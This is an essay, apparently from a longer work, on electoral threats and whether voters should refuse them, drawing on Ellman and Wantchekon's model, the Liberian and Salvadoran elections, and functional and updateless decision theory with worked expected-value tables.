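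Voters also have to trust that their ballots are secret. *Soft Coercion and the Secret Ballot*, a post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives the hypothetical example of Big Johnny, a powerful man who is the subject of disturbing rumours. He is friendly with the mayor, and everyone knows he wants the mayor re-elected. Even if Johnny threatens no one, a voter with a low critical risk may vote for the mayor because she slightly doubts that her ballot is secret.

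Secrecy gives no protection against a threat tied to the election result, because the result is public. In the standard case, the threatener will cause a catastrophe if he loses, no matter who voted against him. A threat against a single village falls between this kind of threat and one against an individual voter. The ACE Project, which publishes guidance on running elections, notes that officials may have to mix the contents of several ballot boxes before counting to keep votes secret. If they count a village's box separately, a candidate can find out how the village voted and punish it, although he still does not know how any one villager voted.

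Secrecy also fails against a good enough predictor, because he does not need proof. Unlike the thug, who has to rely on what the voter tells him afterwards, the predictor relies on what he knows about her beforehand, so lying to him will not help if he can foresee both the lie and the vote. If the threat is tied to the election result, he does not have to predict individual votes. He only needs to know whether enough people will yield, and he might learn that from an opinion poll.

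Ballot secrecy makes threats harder to deter. A voter who has resolved to refuse cannot prove it before or after the election, so she cannot show that threatening her is pointless. The electorate as a whole can still build a reputation for refusing, because the vote totals are public.

### When everyone knows what would cause unrest

Ellman and Wantchekon built a formal model of elections held under threat in *Electoral Competition Under the Threat of Political Unrest* (2000). They place every government policy on a line from −2 to 2. The median voter, who has as many voters to her left as to her right, is at 0 and decides the election. The *strong party*'s ideal policy is −2 and the *weak party*'s is 2. Everyone loses one unit of utility for each unit of distance between the policy and their ideal.

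The strong party can respond to defeat with unrest, such as a coup or riots. In another version, an outsider that shares the party's aims, such as a union or a foreign power, controls the unrest. If unrest occurs, each side suffers a fixed loss instead of its loss from policy. The strong party loses between 0 and 4, the weak party more than 4, and voters at least 4. In the basic version, the parties cannot commit to a policy before the election. The voters choose a winner, the winner sets a policy, and the strong party, if it lost, decides whether to accept that policy.

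Suppose everyone knows that unrest would leave the strong party 1.5 worse off. It will then accept any policy within 1.5 units of its ideal, −2, so the furthest right it will accept is −0.5. Ellman and Wantchekon call this limit its *reservation policy*. The weak party wants a policy as close to 2 as possible but wants even more to avoid unrest, so it chooses −0.5 if it wins. The strong party would face no unrest if it won, so it would choose −2. The median voter therefore loses 0.5 under the weak party and 2 under the strong one. She elects the weak party, and there is no unrest.

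The strong party loses the election because its ability to cause trouble makes its opponent more moderate. But it still gets most of what it wants. Its loss is 1.5 under the weak party's compromise, and would have been 4 if the weak party could safely have chosen 2. Ellman and Wantchekon add that the median voter would elect the strong party if it could promise never to cause unrest. With their numbers, however, she would be indifferent, since the two parties' ideals are equally far from hers.

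Ellman and Wantchekon's example is Chile, where Patricio Aylwin's centre-left coalition took office in 1990 after defeating a right-wing candidate with close ties to the armed forces. Aylwin kept fairly conservative economic policies and continued the market reforms begun under General Pinochet. Ellman and Wantchekon suggest that everyone had learned from sixteen years under Pinochet roughly what the army would tolerate, so voters could trust Aylwin to stay within those limits.

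The result depends on whether a new government can disarm its opponents before it reveals its policy. If it can, the strong party would expect a policy of 2, a loss of 4 for that party, and would prefer to start unrest while it still could. Voters who foresaw this would elect the strong party. They would do the same if the party enjoyed unrest, because no compromise would satisfy it.

### When only the strong party knows

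Voters may also elect the strong party if they do not know how much provocation it will tolerate. Suppose the party is militant with probability 0.4, with a reservation policy of −1.9, and softer with probability 0.6, with a reservation policy of −0.5. Only the strong party knows which type it is. Unrest would reduce the utility of the median voter and the weak party by 5 each.

If the weak party wins, it can choose −1.9, which either kind of strong party would accept, or risk −0.5, which a militant strong party would answer with unrest. If the weak party chooses −0.5, its loss is 5 with probability 0.4 and 2.5 with probability 0.6.

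| Who wins and what follows | Chance of unrest | Weak party's expected loss | Median voter's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak party chooses −1.9 | 0 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Weak party chooses −0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Strong party chooses −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The weak party would gamble, because a loss of 3.5 is smaller than a loss of 3.9. The median voter knows this and expects to lose 2.3 if she elects it, so she chooses the strong party and loses 2. If the weak party could have bound itself to −1.9 before the vote, she would have lost 1.9 instead of 2, and the weak party would have lost 3.9 instead of 4.

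The general formulas in the paper give the same answer. If p is the probability that the strong party is militant, a its reservation policy in that case and b its reservation policy otherwise, then

- the weak party gambles if unrest costs it less than [(2 − a) + (b − 2)(1 − p)]/p, which is 6 here;
- the median voter then prefers the strong party if unrest costs her more than [2 + b(1 − p)]/p, which is 4.25 here.

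A loss of 5 to each of them from unrest falls between these thresholds. If the weak party would lose 7 from unrest, its average loss from the gamble would be 4.3, so it would play safe and win. Voters in this model prefer a weak party that would lose more from unrest than they would.

The strong party benefits from their ignorance. If they knew what it would tolerate, the weak party would win either way, and the median voter would lose an average of only 1.06 (1.9 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6). Asking the strong party would not help her, because a softer party would claim to be militant. If the weak party believed that claim and chose −1.9, the softer party would lose only 0.1 instead of 1.5. Ellsberg's third technique, making the victim unsure what would be rational, can evidently win elections. Ellman and Wantchekon conclude that a strong party has reason both to frighten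 voters about how bad unrest would be and to obscure how willing it is to cause unrest.

### When parties can bind themselves

In established democracies, parties may keep their campaign promises to protect their reputations, so Ellman and Wantchekon also consider parties that can commit to a platform. If everyone knows the strong party's reservation policy, both parties move to it, or to the centre if the strong party would tolerate a policy to the right of centre. Either can then win, unless the strong party controls the unrest itself, values holding office and has a reservation policy to the left of centre. In that case, it can offer a policy slightly closer to the median voter than its rival safely can, because it would not riot against its own victory. Voters then elect the strong party, even though both parties have moderated their platforms.

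When only the strong party knows how militant an outsider is, the platforms can move apart. The strong party takes an extreme position to suggest that the threat is serious, and the weak party stays where it is, hoping voters will doubt this. Ellman and Wantchekon see this in Britain's election of February 1974, held amid serious labour disruption. Labour proposed a pact with the unions, expecting voters to fear more strikes. The Conservatives asked for a mandate to limit wage rises and face down the unions, but Labour narrowly won.

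Ellman and Wantchekon give a similar account of Taiwan's 1996 presidential election. China held nine months of military exercises before the vote to discourage moves towards independence, and two of the three main parties responded by becoming more defiant. Ellman and Wantchekon attribute this to uncertainty about what China would do. President Lee Teng-hui, who belonged to one of the two defiant parties, won comfortably, and China did not attack. So voters do not always give way under threat, although the result doesn't show whether these voters refused on principle or thought China was bluffing.

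### Would a reputation for refusing help?

Both the strong party in this model and the threatener in the standard case may cause a catastrophe if they lose, but for different reasons. The threatener would rather not follow through, and threatens only because he expects the voters to yield. The militant strong party would lose 1.5 by accepting a policy of −0.5 and only 0.1 by causing unrest. It therefore prefers unrest to its rival's policy, and would cause unrest even if it had always known that no voter could be frightened.

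A reputation for refusing would therefore not deter a militant party. If the voters in the example always elected the weak party and everybody knew this, the weak party would still gamble on −0.5, and the strong party would still cause unrest whenever it was militant. The median voter would lose 2.3 on average instead of 2 and would face just as much danger at the next election. By the baseline used in the rock test, a militant party that announces what it will do is giving a warning, so the argument for refusal does not apply.

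If peacekeepers raised a militant party's cost of unrest from 0.1 to 1.5, it too would accept −0.5, and the median voter would lose only 0.5. The weak party could also prevent unrest by making a binding promise to choose −1.9, but the median voter would be barely better off than under the strong party.

Refusal could still affect a softer party that pretends to be militant to win votes, because pretending would no longer win any. The party might keep pretending anyway to get concessions from the government. Ellman and Wantchekon also treat how much each side would lose from unrest as fixed, so their model leaves out parties that arm themselves because frightened voters yield. Refusal might deter those parties from arming.

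### Liberia, 1997

Liberia held a presidential election in July 1997 after a civil war that had lasted about eight years and killed more than 200,000 people. Charles Taylor, whose forces had started the war, stood against Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former World Bank economist. He won nearly 75 per cent of the vote.

Many Liberians believed that Taylor would return to war if he lost. Ellman and Wantchekon report that he presented himself as the candidate who could bring peace, and that he threatened the election commission with large-scale violence if it postponed the vote. Although this threat concerned only the date of the vote, they think it showed voters what he might do if they rejected him. They conclude that Liberians elected the strong party to secure peace, as their model predicts when voters fear unrest and do not trust the weak party to avoid it.

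Taylor's large victory does not show that voters thought war was likely. If their losses were similar to those in the standard case, a 2 per cent chance of war would have been enough to make them yield, and nobody could have been 98 per cent sure that Taylor would accept defeat peacefully.

He also had more money than his rivals, his own radio broadcasts, and patronage to hand out, especially in the large part of the country that his forces had controlled during the war. Some people may have voted for him for these reasons and not from fear, but it is impossible to tell from the national total how many did.

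Electing Taylor did not bring Liberia lasting peace. Rebels took up arms against his government in 1999, starting a second civil war that ended only in 2003, when he resigned and went into exile. Voters who chose him to prevent a war may still have been right that he would have started one if he had lost.

### El Salvador and the appeal of former belligerents

El Salvador's 1994 election, the first after its civil war, is a harder test of the same explanation because many poor voters had a strong material reason to vote against ARENA, the governing right-wing party, which opposed land reform. ARENA's main rival was the FMLN, the former guerrilla movement. Ellman and Wantchekon cite a survey in which 51 per cent of the rural population had no land, while 2.9 per cent of landowners held 46 per cent of it. Peasants had consistently favoured reform, yet the typical rural voter chose ARENA.

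According to polls from that year, 65.6 per cent of voters believed the military backed ARENA. Right-wing militias had killed six leading members of the FMLN since 1992, and even some FMLN officials thought their party's victory might endanger the country's stability. Ellman and Wantchekon argue that peasants gave up land reform to avoid a return to violence.

They find support in the congressional elections of 1997, held after the danger had receded. The FMLN won 32.1 per cent of the vote to ARENA's 33.3 per cent and more than quadrupled the number of towns it governed. They call this a defeat for ARENA, although their own figures put it slightly ahead in the congressional vote. They also deny that voters were reacting against ARENA's free-market policies, because the economy was growing by 4 per cent a year. This is weak evidence about people without land, who may have seen little of that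 growth.

Parties with deep roots in wartime armed groups have won democratic elections in many countries despite their atrocities. In *Voting for Victors*, Sarah Zukerman Daly (2019) examined why citizens elect people who have committed violence against civilians. She used data on postwar elections around the world between 1970 and 2010, along with voting records, surveys, archives and interviews from El Salvador.

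Daly's book *Violent Victors* adds survey experiments and case studies of victims who voted in Latin America. She argues that belligerent parties succeed by campaigning as the best providers of future peace, and that they often win votes from people they targeted in the war as well as from their core supporters. *Why Do Belligerent Actors Win Free Elections?*, a Columbia News article about the book, reports her finding that victims often vote for the perpetrators freely. She also argues that, despite common fears, postwar elections need not lead to renewed violence.

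Ellman and Wantchekon give a slightly different explanation. In their model, voters elect the strong party because of what it would do if it lost. But voters might also choose a former army commander because they expect him to control other armed groups, deter rebels or keep his own soldiers in order. They would then be choosing him for a service, as they might choose an economist during a financial crisis. The two reasons are hard to separate in practice, because the candidate best able to prevent violence is often also best able to start it.

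One way to tell whether a voter is yielding to a threat is to ask whether she would still choose the former belligerent if she were certain that he would accept defeat. If she would, she is not yielding, and a policy of refusing to yield gives her no reason to change her vote. According to the survey that Ellman and Wantchekon cite for Liberia, people wanted to end the war and elect a strong leader who could stay in office. A voter could want this because she feared Taylor's soldiers or because she hoped he would restrain the other factions' soldiers, so the survey does not show which reason was more common.

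## The argument that a predicted voter should refuse

The argument for refusal relies on the threatener's skill as a predictor. Voters cannot justify refusing by doubting his word, because in the standard case they know he is not bluffing. The argument has four premises.

1. The threatener makes the threat only if he predicts that the voters will yield.
2. His prediction depends on the voters' decision procedure, meaning the way they get from their beliefs and aims to a vote.
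3. A rational agent judges a choice by everything that depends on her decision procedure, and not only by what the act itself brings about.
4. If the voters' procedure leads them to refuse, he makes no threat and they lose 0. If it leads them to yield, he makes the threat and they lose 10.

The voters should therefore refuse, even if they have already heard the threat.

### Facts about the case and claims about rationality

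The first premise is a stipulation about the threatener. It would be false of a candidate who threatens voters whatever he expects of them, perhaps to impress his own followers, and his voters could not use this argument. The fourth premise follows from the first two and the payoffs, as long as he predicts accurately. (If he sometimes mistakes refusers for yielders, refusing carries some risk of catastrophe.)

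The case stipulates only part of the second premise. It makes the threatener a good predictor, but a good prediction does not have to depend on how the voters decide. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it, in contrast to being merely correlated. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

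If a candidate predicts what voters will do by working through their reasoning, the forecast depends on how they decide. Another candidate may simply count the pensioners, having noticed that older electorates tend to yield. His forecast would be the same even if these particular voters reasoned their way to refusal, so their refusal could not have deterred him from making the threat. An opinion poll falls between these methods, because it reveals how voters decide only if they reason the same way when they answer the poll as when they hear the threat.

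Defenders of CDT reject the third premise, which is a claim about rationality, because no vote can change a prediction the threatener has already made.

The argument also depends on a strong version of this premise, because agents who follow evidential decision theory (EDT) take predictions into account too, yet yield once they have heard the threat. An agent will refuse only if she considers the things that depend on her decision procedure even after she has seen how they turned out.

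Yudkowsky and Soares defend the strong version with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in box B only if he predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the other box if she saw both boxes full. Most people think that an agent who sees the million should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her with Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy will take the hitchhiker to the city only if she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive.

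Many people think the hitchhiker should pay. Yet in both problems the agent has received something worth $1,000,000 because somebody predicted that she would later give up $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people treat the cases differently because cheating a rescuer seems wrong, and they distrust intuitions that change with the story. The same caution applies to blackmail, since refusing looks braver than paying.

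They also give arguments that rely less on stories. They say that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had. They add that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. Voters who yield fail this standard, because they would be better off if a broken transmitter kept them from hearing threats and the threatener knew it.

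Their main argument is that agents who refuse do better. They say that followers of any theory would be glad to learn that a beloved daughter had adopted FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. But a defender of CDT can agree that a disposition to refuse is worth having and still deny that acting on it is rational once the threat has arrived.

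### Mechanical blackmail

The closest model for the election is a dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both him and his victim. He has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless she wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. He cannot stop it himself, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. He predicts her perfectly and starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay. She then receives a letter demanding the money.

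A victim who follows CDT takes it as fixed that the program is running. She loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays.

A victim who follows EDT calculates what to expect from each act, given that she has received the letter. She gets the same figures and also pays. However, a perfect predictor never sends a letter to someone who will refuse. Receiving the letter and refusing therefore has a probability of zero, so she cannot calculate an expected value for refusing. In the paper's version of EDT, an agent ignores acts with zero probability, so she considers only paying.

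A victim who follows FDT considers each answer her procedure could give to such a letter.

1. Suppose the answer is "pay". The blackmailer predicts this and starts the program. She receives the letter, pays and loses $1,000.
2. Suppose the answer is "refuse". The blackmailer predicts this and does not start the program. No letter arrives, and she loses nothing.
3. Losing nothing is better than losing $1,000, so she refuses.

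| Theory | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pay |
| EDT | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000, or undefined | Pay |
| FDT | −$1,000 | $0 | Refuse |

The victim imagines a world without the letter while she is holding it, which seems odd but follows from how an FDT agent uses what she observes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model of this case, one variable stands for her answer if she receives a letter and another for what she does if she doesn't. The blackmailer's prediction determines which variable controls her behaviour. By reading the letter, she learns that she is now setting the first variable. She does not assume that the letter would have arrived whatever answer she chose, because the blackmailer sent it only after predicting that answer.

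When the CDT victim considers refusing, she also imagines an impossible world, one in which a perfect predictor has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that both agents reason about impossible worlds, but they think it more useful to imagine one in which the prediction is still right.

In the election, the threatener's victory corresponds to the $1,000, and the catastrophe to publication. The program guarantees that the threat will be carried out, as the standard case stipulates, but a real candidate can call off an uprising. The blackmail victim also decides alone, while a voter who refuses may be outvoted by others who yield.

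### Counterfactual blackmail and the choice of policies

Soares and Fallenstein use a similar dilemma, counterfactual blackmail, to argue that agents should choose policies. The victim is an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher has its source code and can therefore predict it perfectly. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once he releases it, the agent has a day to prevent the crash by wiring him $100 million. He is very averse to risk and will release the virus only if he is quite sure the agent will pay.

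An agent that follows CDT pays once the virus is out, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But if a follower of CDT were designing an agent for this situation, they would design one that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should choose between the policies of always paying and never paying, as its designer would.

The researcher has to work out what the agent would do if it saw a virus, so the agent acts as if it could not tell whether it was seeing a real one or was only part of his forecast. Voters can reason in the same way, because an accurate threatener has already imagined them hearing the threat and predicted what they would conclude.

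However, the payoffs in these cases are very different. A blackmailer who cares only about his average payoff would make the threat if the probability of the victim giving in is higher than the value in the last column of this table.

| Case | Victim's loss from giving in | Victim's loss from the harm | Blackmailer's gain if it works | Blackmailer's loss if it fails | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
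| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | $100 million | $150 million | 60% |
| Standard case | 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 80% |

The mechanical blackmailer has to be almost certain that his victim will yield, because if he is wrong he loses a thousand times what he hopes to gain. The researcher's payoffs would justify releasing the virus at any confidence above 60 per cent, so the case also depends on assuming that he dislikes risk. The threatener in the standard case is also less cautious than the mechanical blackmailer, so it is less safe to assume that he makes threats only when he is sure.

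Refusal is also harder in the election than in counterfactual blackmail. An agent that refuses after the researcher has mispredicted it loses 1.5 times what it would have lost by paying, while voters in the same position lose 100 times what they would have lost by yielding. The researcher also has a copy of the agent's code, whereas a candidate has to judge an electorate from the outside.

### When the prediction comes first

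Choosing policies does not protect the agent if it still counts only the causal effects of its choice. Soares and Fallenstein show this with retro blackmail. Before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, he obtains the agent's original source code, and the agent then has a chance to rewrite itself so that it always refuses. He knows about this chance and has to predict what the agent will do with it.

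A CDT agent declines to rewrite itself. It reasons that the researcher is studying a copy of its old code, which nothing it does now can affect. If the copy would become a refuser, he will leave the agent alone whatever the agent does. If the copy would not, he will release the virus, and the agent will then want to be able to pay. An agent sure of the second possibility would pay up to $50 million to avoid becoming a refuser, since refusing would cost it $150 million and paying the researcher $100 million.

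A better agent would notice that the copy faces the same choice and reasons the same way. If the agent rewrites itself, so will the copy, and the researcher will foresee this and not release the virus. Soares and Fallenstein identify this recognition of shared reasoning as the second idea behind UDT, along with choosing policies. It corresponds to the second and third premises of the argument for refusal, because the agent treats the forecast as depending on its procedure even though it cannot causally affect the forecast.

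Something similar could happen in an election if the threatener had studied the voters before the campaign began. If somebody then offered them an enforceable pledge to refuse, voters who follow CDT would turn it down, thinking the threatener had already formed his opinion of them. They would have signed gladly if he had not yet begun his research.

### XOR blackmail

In the cases so far, followers of CDT and EDT both pay. They disagree about XOR blackmail, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Levinstein and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He then writes her a letter asking for $1,000, which he sends only if exactly one of these statements is true:

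- she has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter;
- she has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

If she follows EDT, she pays. Given the letter, paying means she has no termites, and losing $1,000 is better news than losing $1,000,000. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. A homeowner who always pays has termites just as often as one who always refuses, and the one who pays also loses $1,000 whenever her house is sound.

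In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, an investor thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the predictor asks for $100 million. An investor that would refuse loses an average of $0.6 million (0.004 × $150 million). One that would pay has the same average loss from scandals, but also pays $100 million in the 99.6 per cent of cases without one, so its average loss is $100.2 million.

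The standard defense of EDT in the smoking case described earlier is that an agent who already knows how much she wants to smoke learns nothing more about her health by smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares say this defense is unavailable here, because an EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly.

Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. The CDT homeowner refuses because paying cannot remove termites. The FDT homeowner accepts that her decision procedure affects when the predictor writes to her. She reasons that if she were someone who paid, and her house had termites, she would not have received the letter but would still have had the termites.

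In the election version, voters have heard that a neighbouring country may invade. An honest candidate who knows the truth explains that he is making his speech because either there will be no invasion and the voters will elect him, or there will be an invasion and they will not. Voters who follow EDT elect him, because his victory would prove that there will be no invasion. Voters who follow CDT or FDT vote for his rival.

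This candidate has not threatened anyone. By the distinctions drawn earlier, his speech is closer to a warning, because the voters' choice does not affect whether the invasion comes. Refusing him is also safe, whereas refusing the threatener in the standard case causes the catastrophe. A voter therefore cannot cite XOR blackmail as a reason to refuse a real threat. The example explains why the third premise is limited to what *depends* on the agent's procedure. If she counted everything correlated with her choice, she would yield to this candidate merely because yielding is evidence that no invasion is coming.

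### What FDT and UDT take as given

Levinstein and Soares describe FDT as a generalization of UDT, and under both theories the voter should refuse in the standard case. The theories differ in how much she reconsiders when she hears the threat. A UDT voter chooses a complete policy for every situation, while an FDT voter who uses the published equations chooses only her procedure's response to this threat and takes its responses in other situations as given.

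This makes no difference if there is only one possible threat. With two, it can cause the same problem as in the earlier coin toss example. Suppose the threatener can threaten either an uprising or a blockade, and the voters would yield to either. A voter who reconsiders only her answer to the uprising finds that refusing would gain her nothing, because the threatener would foresee it and threaten a blockade instead, and she would still lose 10. The same is true if she reconsiders only her answer to the blockade. But if she chooses both answers together, she can refuse both threats and lose nothing. An FDT voter could avoid the problem by recognizing that both answers come from the same reasoning, or by using the version of FDT that selects whole policies.

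Neither theory has the voter hold the threat itself fixed, although the notation can obscure this. For the problem with two transparent boxes, Yudkowsky and Soares write the observation that box B is full into the formula for the agent's expected payoff. But their calculation also includes the possibility that the predictor erred and left the box empty, so they do not really hold the observation fixed. If an FDT voter did hold the threat fixed, she would have to assume, when she imagined refusing, that the threatener had misread her. Refusing would then be worth −1,000, so she would yield.

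### Refusing without a commitment

Voters who follow CDT would want to bind themselves to refuse before the threatener makes his forecast. If they are sure that he would otherwise make the threat, binding themselves in a way he can see in time is worth up to 10 to them. The victim of mechanical blackmail would likewise pay up to $1,000 to be bound. But voters have to think of this beforehand, and the secret ballot makes it hard to bind themselves visibly.

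Yudkowsky objects to saying that an FDT or UDT voter refuses because she behaves as if she had made such a commitment. When he discussed the Michigan voters, he insisted that agents who follow LDT make no commitments or precommitments, but calculate the right act in a single step, using more sensible hypotheticals than CDT provides. On his view, people need to talk about commitments only when their own theory would lead them to act in a way they would like to prevent. A hitchhiker who follows LDT pays the driver because she calculates that paying is better, not to honour a promise.

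If a threat takes voters by surprise, those who follow CDT and have made no binding pledge will yield, while those who calculate as Yudkowsky describes will refuse even if they have never thought about blackmail before. A CDT voter will also break a pledge that turns out to be unenforceable. An LDT voter needs no pledge to refuse, but her refusal protects her only if the threatener could foresee it.

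Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, calls this advantage *costless commitment*. An FDT agent who faces an accurate predictor treats her decision procedure as if it were as visible as a public promise. She can then act as she would have wanted to commit to acting, without spending resources on a way to bind herself. Topper adds that this works better the more accurate the predictor is.

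In Topper's version of the hitchhiker problem, the driver judges correctly only 70 per cent of the time. A hitchhiker who would pay him loses 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $1,000,000, or $300,700 on average, because he sometimes takes her for a liar and leaves her behind. One who would not pay loses $700,000 on average, so a hitchhiker who follows FDT and pays is $399,300 better off, even without a contract. But if she could sign an enforceable contract in front of the driver, he would not have to guess, and she would lose only the $1,000. The contract would therefore be worth up to $299,700 even to a follower of FDT. Voters who face a poor predictor could benefit from a public pledge for the same reason, whichever theory they follow.

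Topper also simulated populations in which agents following different theories played games against one another, and the more successful agents multiplied. In one simulation, 10,000 agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators got 7 each, and two defectors got 4 each. If one agent defected and her opponent cooperated, she got 10 and her opponent got 1. A third of the agents followed FDT, a third always defected, as CDT recommends, and a third always cooperated. Each agent received a signal of her opponent's type that was right 90 per cent of the time.

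The FDT agents cooperated when the signal identified their opponent as another FDT agent, and defected otherwise. In the first generation they could expect an average of 6.8 each, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators, and in later generations they took over the population. When the signal was right 60 per cent of the time or less, they always defected and did exactly as well as the CDT agents. They began to win again at about 65 per cent accuracy.

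The results were similar for the problem with two transparent boxes. When the predictor was 99 per cent accurate, FDT spread through the population even if every agent started out following CDT. With randomly chosen prizes and accuracies, FDT quickly became dominant in three of six runs. The lowest accuracy among those three was about 69 per cent.

These simulations support the claim that FDT agents prosper among people who can predict them moderately well. They do not establish the third premise, since a defender of CDT can accept that one-boxers get rich and still think them irrational. None of the games involved blackmail, and in the box problem a mistaken prediction does an FDT agent little harm. If the predictor wrongly leaves box B empty, the agent still takes $1,000 from the other box. A voter who refuses after a similar mistake suffers the catastrophe, so a population of refusers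 could do much worse under threat than the FDT agents did in these games.

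## How much risk of catastrophe refusal can bear

Real candidates misread voters. A candidate who mistakes refusers for yielders will threaten them, they will refuse, and the catastrophe may follow. Refusing can still be a better policy than yielding if such mistakes are rare enough. The condition below gives the maximum rate of such mistakes. It comes from applying expected-value arithmetic to the standard case, not from any of the papers discussed so far.

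### The refusal condition

The calculation needs six quantities:

- a is the chance that the voters face a threat if their policy is to yield;
- b is the chance that they face a threat if their policy is to refuse;
- e is the chance of follow-through after a refusal;
- C is what the voters lose by yielding;
- L is what they lose in the catastrophe;
- d is the chance that the catastrophe comes even though they yielded.

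The calculation includes d because giving a violent candidate what he wants does not always bring peace, as Liberians found after electing Taylor.

Voters who yield lose C whenever they face a threat, and with probability d they lose L as well. Their average loss is a(C + dL). Voters who refuse lose L if they face a threat and the threatener follows through, so their average loss is beL. Refusal is the better policy when

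b·e·L < a·(C + d·L).

Suppose that voters who yield are threatened in half of all elections, and that threateners follow through after half of all refusals. Then a and e are both 0.5. With C at 10, the limits on b are as follows.

| Loss in the catastrophe (L) | Chance of it after yielding (d) | Average loss from yielding | Refusal is better if b is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 0.01 |
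| 1,000 | 0.05 | 30 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 5 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 25,005 | about 0.05 |

In the first row, refusers lose 500b on average, which is less than 5 only if b is below 0.01. Refusal therefore has to reduce the frequency of threats from one election in two to less than one in a hundred.

If yielding always prevents the catastrophe, a worse catastrophe makes refusal harder to justify. With L at 1,000,000, voters would need to know that a policy of refusal keeps the chance of a threat below 1 in 100,000. Nobody could know this about a real candidate. But if the catastrophe still happens 5 per cent of the time when voters yield, making it a thousand times worse lowers the highest acceptable chance of a threat only from 0.06 to about 0.05.

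Dividing both sides of the condition by L shows why. The condition becomes b·e < a·(C/L + d), which approaches b·e < a·d as L grows and C/L shrinks towards zero. The left side is now the chance of catastrophe under a policy of refusal, and the right side is the chance under a policy of yielding. When the catastrophe is bad enough, the harm the threatener would do in office becomes negligible by comparison, and voters should choose whichever policy makes the catastrophe less likely.

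For example, suppose b is 0.055 and d is 0.05. The chance of catastrophe is then 2.75 per cent if the voters refuse and 2.5 per cent if they yield. If L is 1,000, refusal is still slightly better, with an average loss of 27.5 against 30, because refusers seldom have to live under the threatener. If L is 1,000,000, the average loss is 27,500 if they refuse and 25,005 if they yield, so the voters should yield.

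Under FDT and UDT, whether a voter should refuse therefore depends on both the threats that a policy of refusal prevents and the catastrophes it causes. A voter who follows either theory may have to yield if they think this candidate often wrongly predicts that refusers will yield.

The condition is closely related to Ellsberg's critical risk. Voters who follow CDT and have already heard the threat take it as given, so they refuse only if e is below C/L + d. Voters who choose policies multiply e by b/a before comparing it with the same threshold. If refusing makes threats ten times rarer, voters in the standard case can refuse at a follow-through rate of up to 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

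Yielding may also invite further threats. The condition stays the same if a and b stand for the number of threats the voters expect over a period. Voters who expect four threats in a generation if they yield can tolerate eight times as many threats when they refuse as voters who expect yielding to bring half a threat on average.

### How accurate the threatener must be

In the standard case, follow-through is certain and yielding prevents the catastrophe, so refusal is better only if refusers face less than one-hundredth as many threats as yielders. If the threatener recognizes yielders and refusers with the same accuracy, p, then a is p and b is 1 − p, so p must be above about 99.01 per cent.

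Against the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who has been right 99 per cent of the time, refusers do slightly worse than yielders, losing 10 on average rather than 9.9. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000,000, refusers would do better only if he were right more than 99.999 per cent of the time.

The threatener's caution helps refusers too, since he needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that the voters will yield. But this is not enough to protect them. Suppose that half of all electorates would yield, and that he is right about four-fifths of the electorates he is 80 per cent sure of. If his evidence were never stronger than that, one in five of his threats would reach refusers, so they would face a quarter as many threats as yielders. Refusing is better than yielding only if refusers face no more than a hundredth as many.

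This worst-case ratio of a quarter is the threatener's gain from a successful threat divided by his loss from a failed one, 5/20. Refusers can tolerate a ratio of only C/L, or 10/1,000. In mechanical blackmail and counterfactual blackmail, the two ratios are equal, because the blackmailer and his victim would gain and lose the same sums. Refusal is then the better policy against a blackmailer who threatens only when he expects to profit, at least if half or fewer of his possible victims would yield. To be as cautious as that blackmailer, the threatener in the standard case would have to lose 500 from a failed threat instead of 20. Refusal therefore looks safer in the decision theorists' dilemmas than it would be in an election.

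Refusers also depend on the threatener being able to tell them apart from electorates that would yield. If nine electorates in ten would yield, he could threaten all of them without studying any. He would gain 5 from each of the nine that yielded and lose 20 on the one that refused, for an average profit of 2.5 per threat. A policy of refusal would then not deter him unless he had a reason to look more closely.

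### When refusers are a bare majority

So far, the voters have counted as one agent. Now suppose that 101 people vote, of whom 41 support the threatener anyway and 60 oppose him. He needs 51 votes, so he wins if at least 10 of the 60 yield. If 50 or fewer refuse, their refusal does not change the result. If 51 or more refuse, he cannot win. He makes no threat if he foresaw this, but if he misjudged them, they defeat him and the catastrophe follows.

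Suppose his estimate of the number of refusers can be wrong by up to five in either direction, with every error equally likely. If he estimates 47, the true number is between 42 and 52. He would win in nine of those eleven cases, or 82 per cent, so he makes the threat. If he estimates 48, he would win in only eight of eleven, or 73 per cent, so he stays silent.

| Refusers among the 60 opponents | Chance that he makes the threat | What happens if he does | Voters' average loss |
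|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 100% | He wins | 10 |
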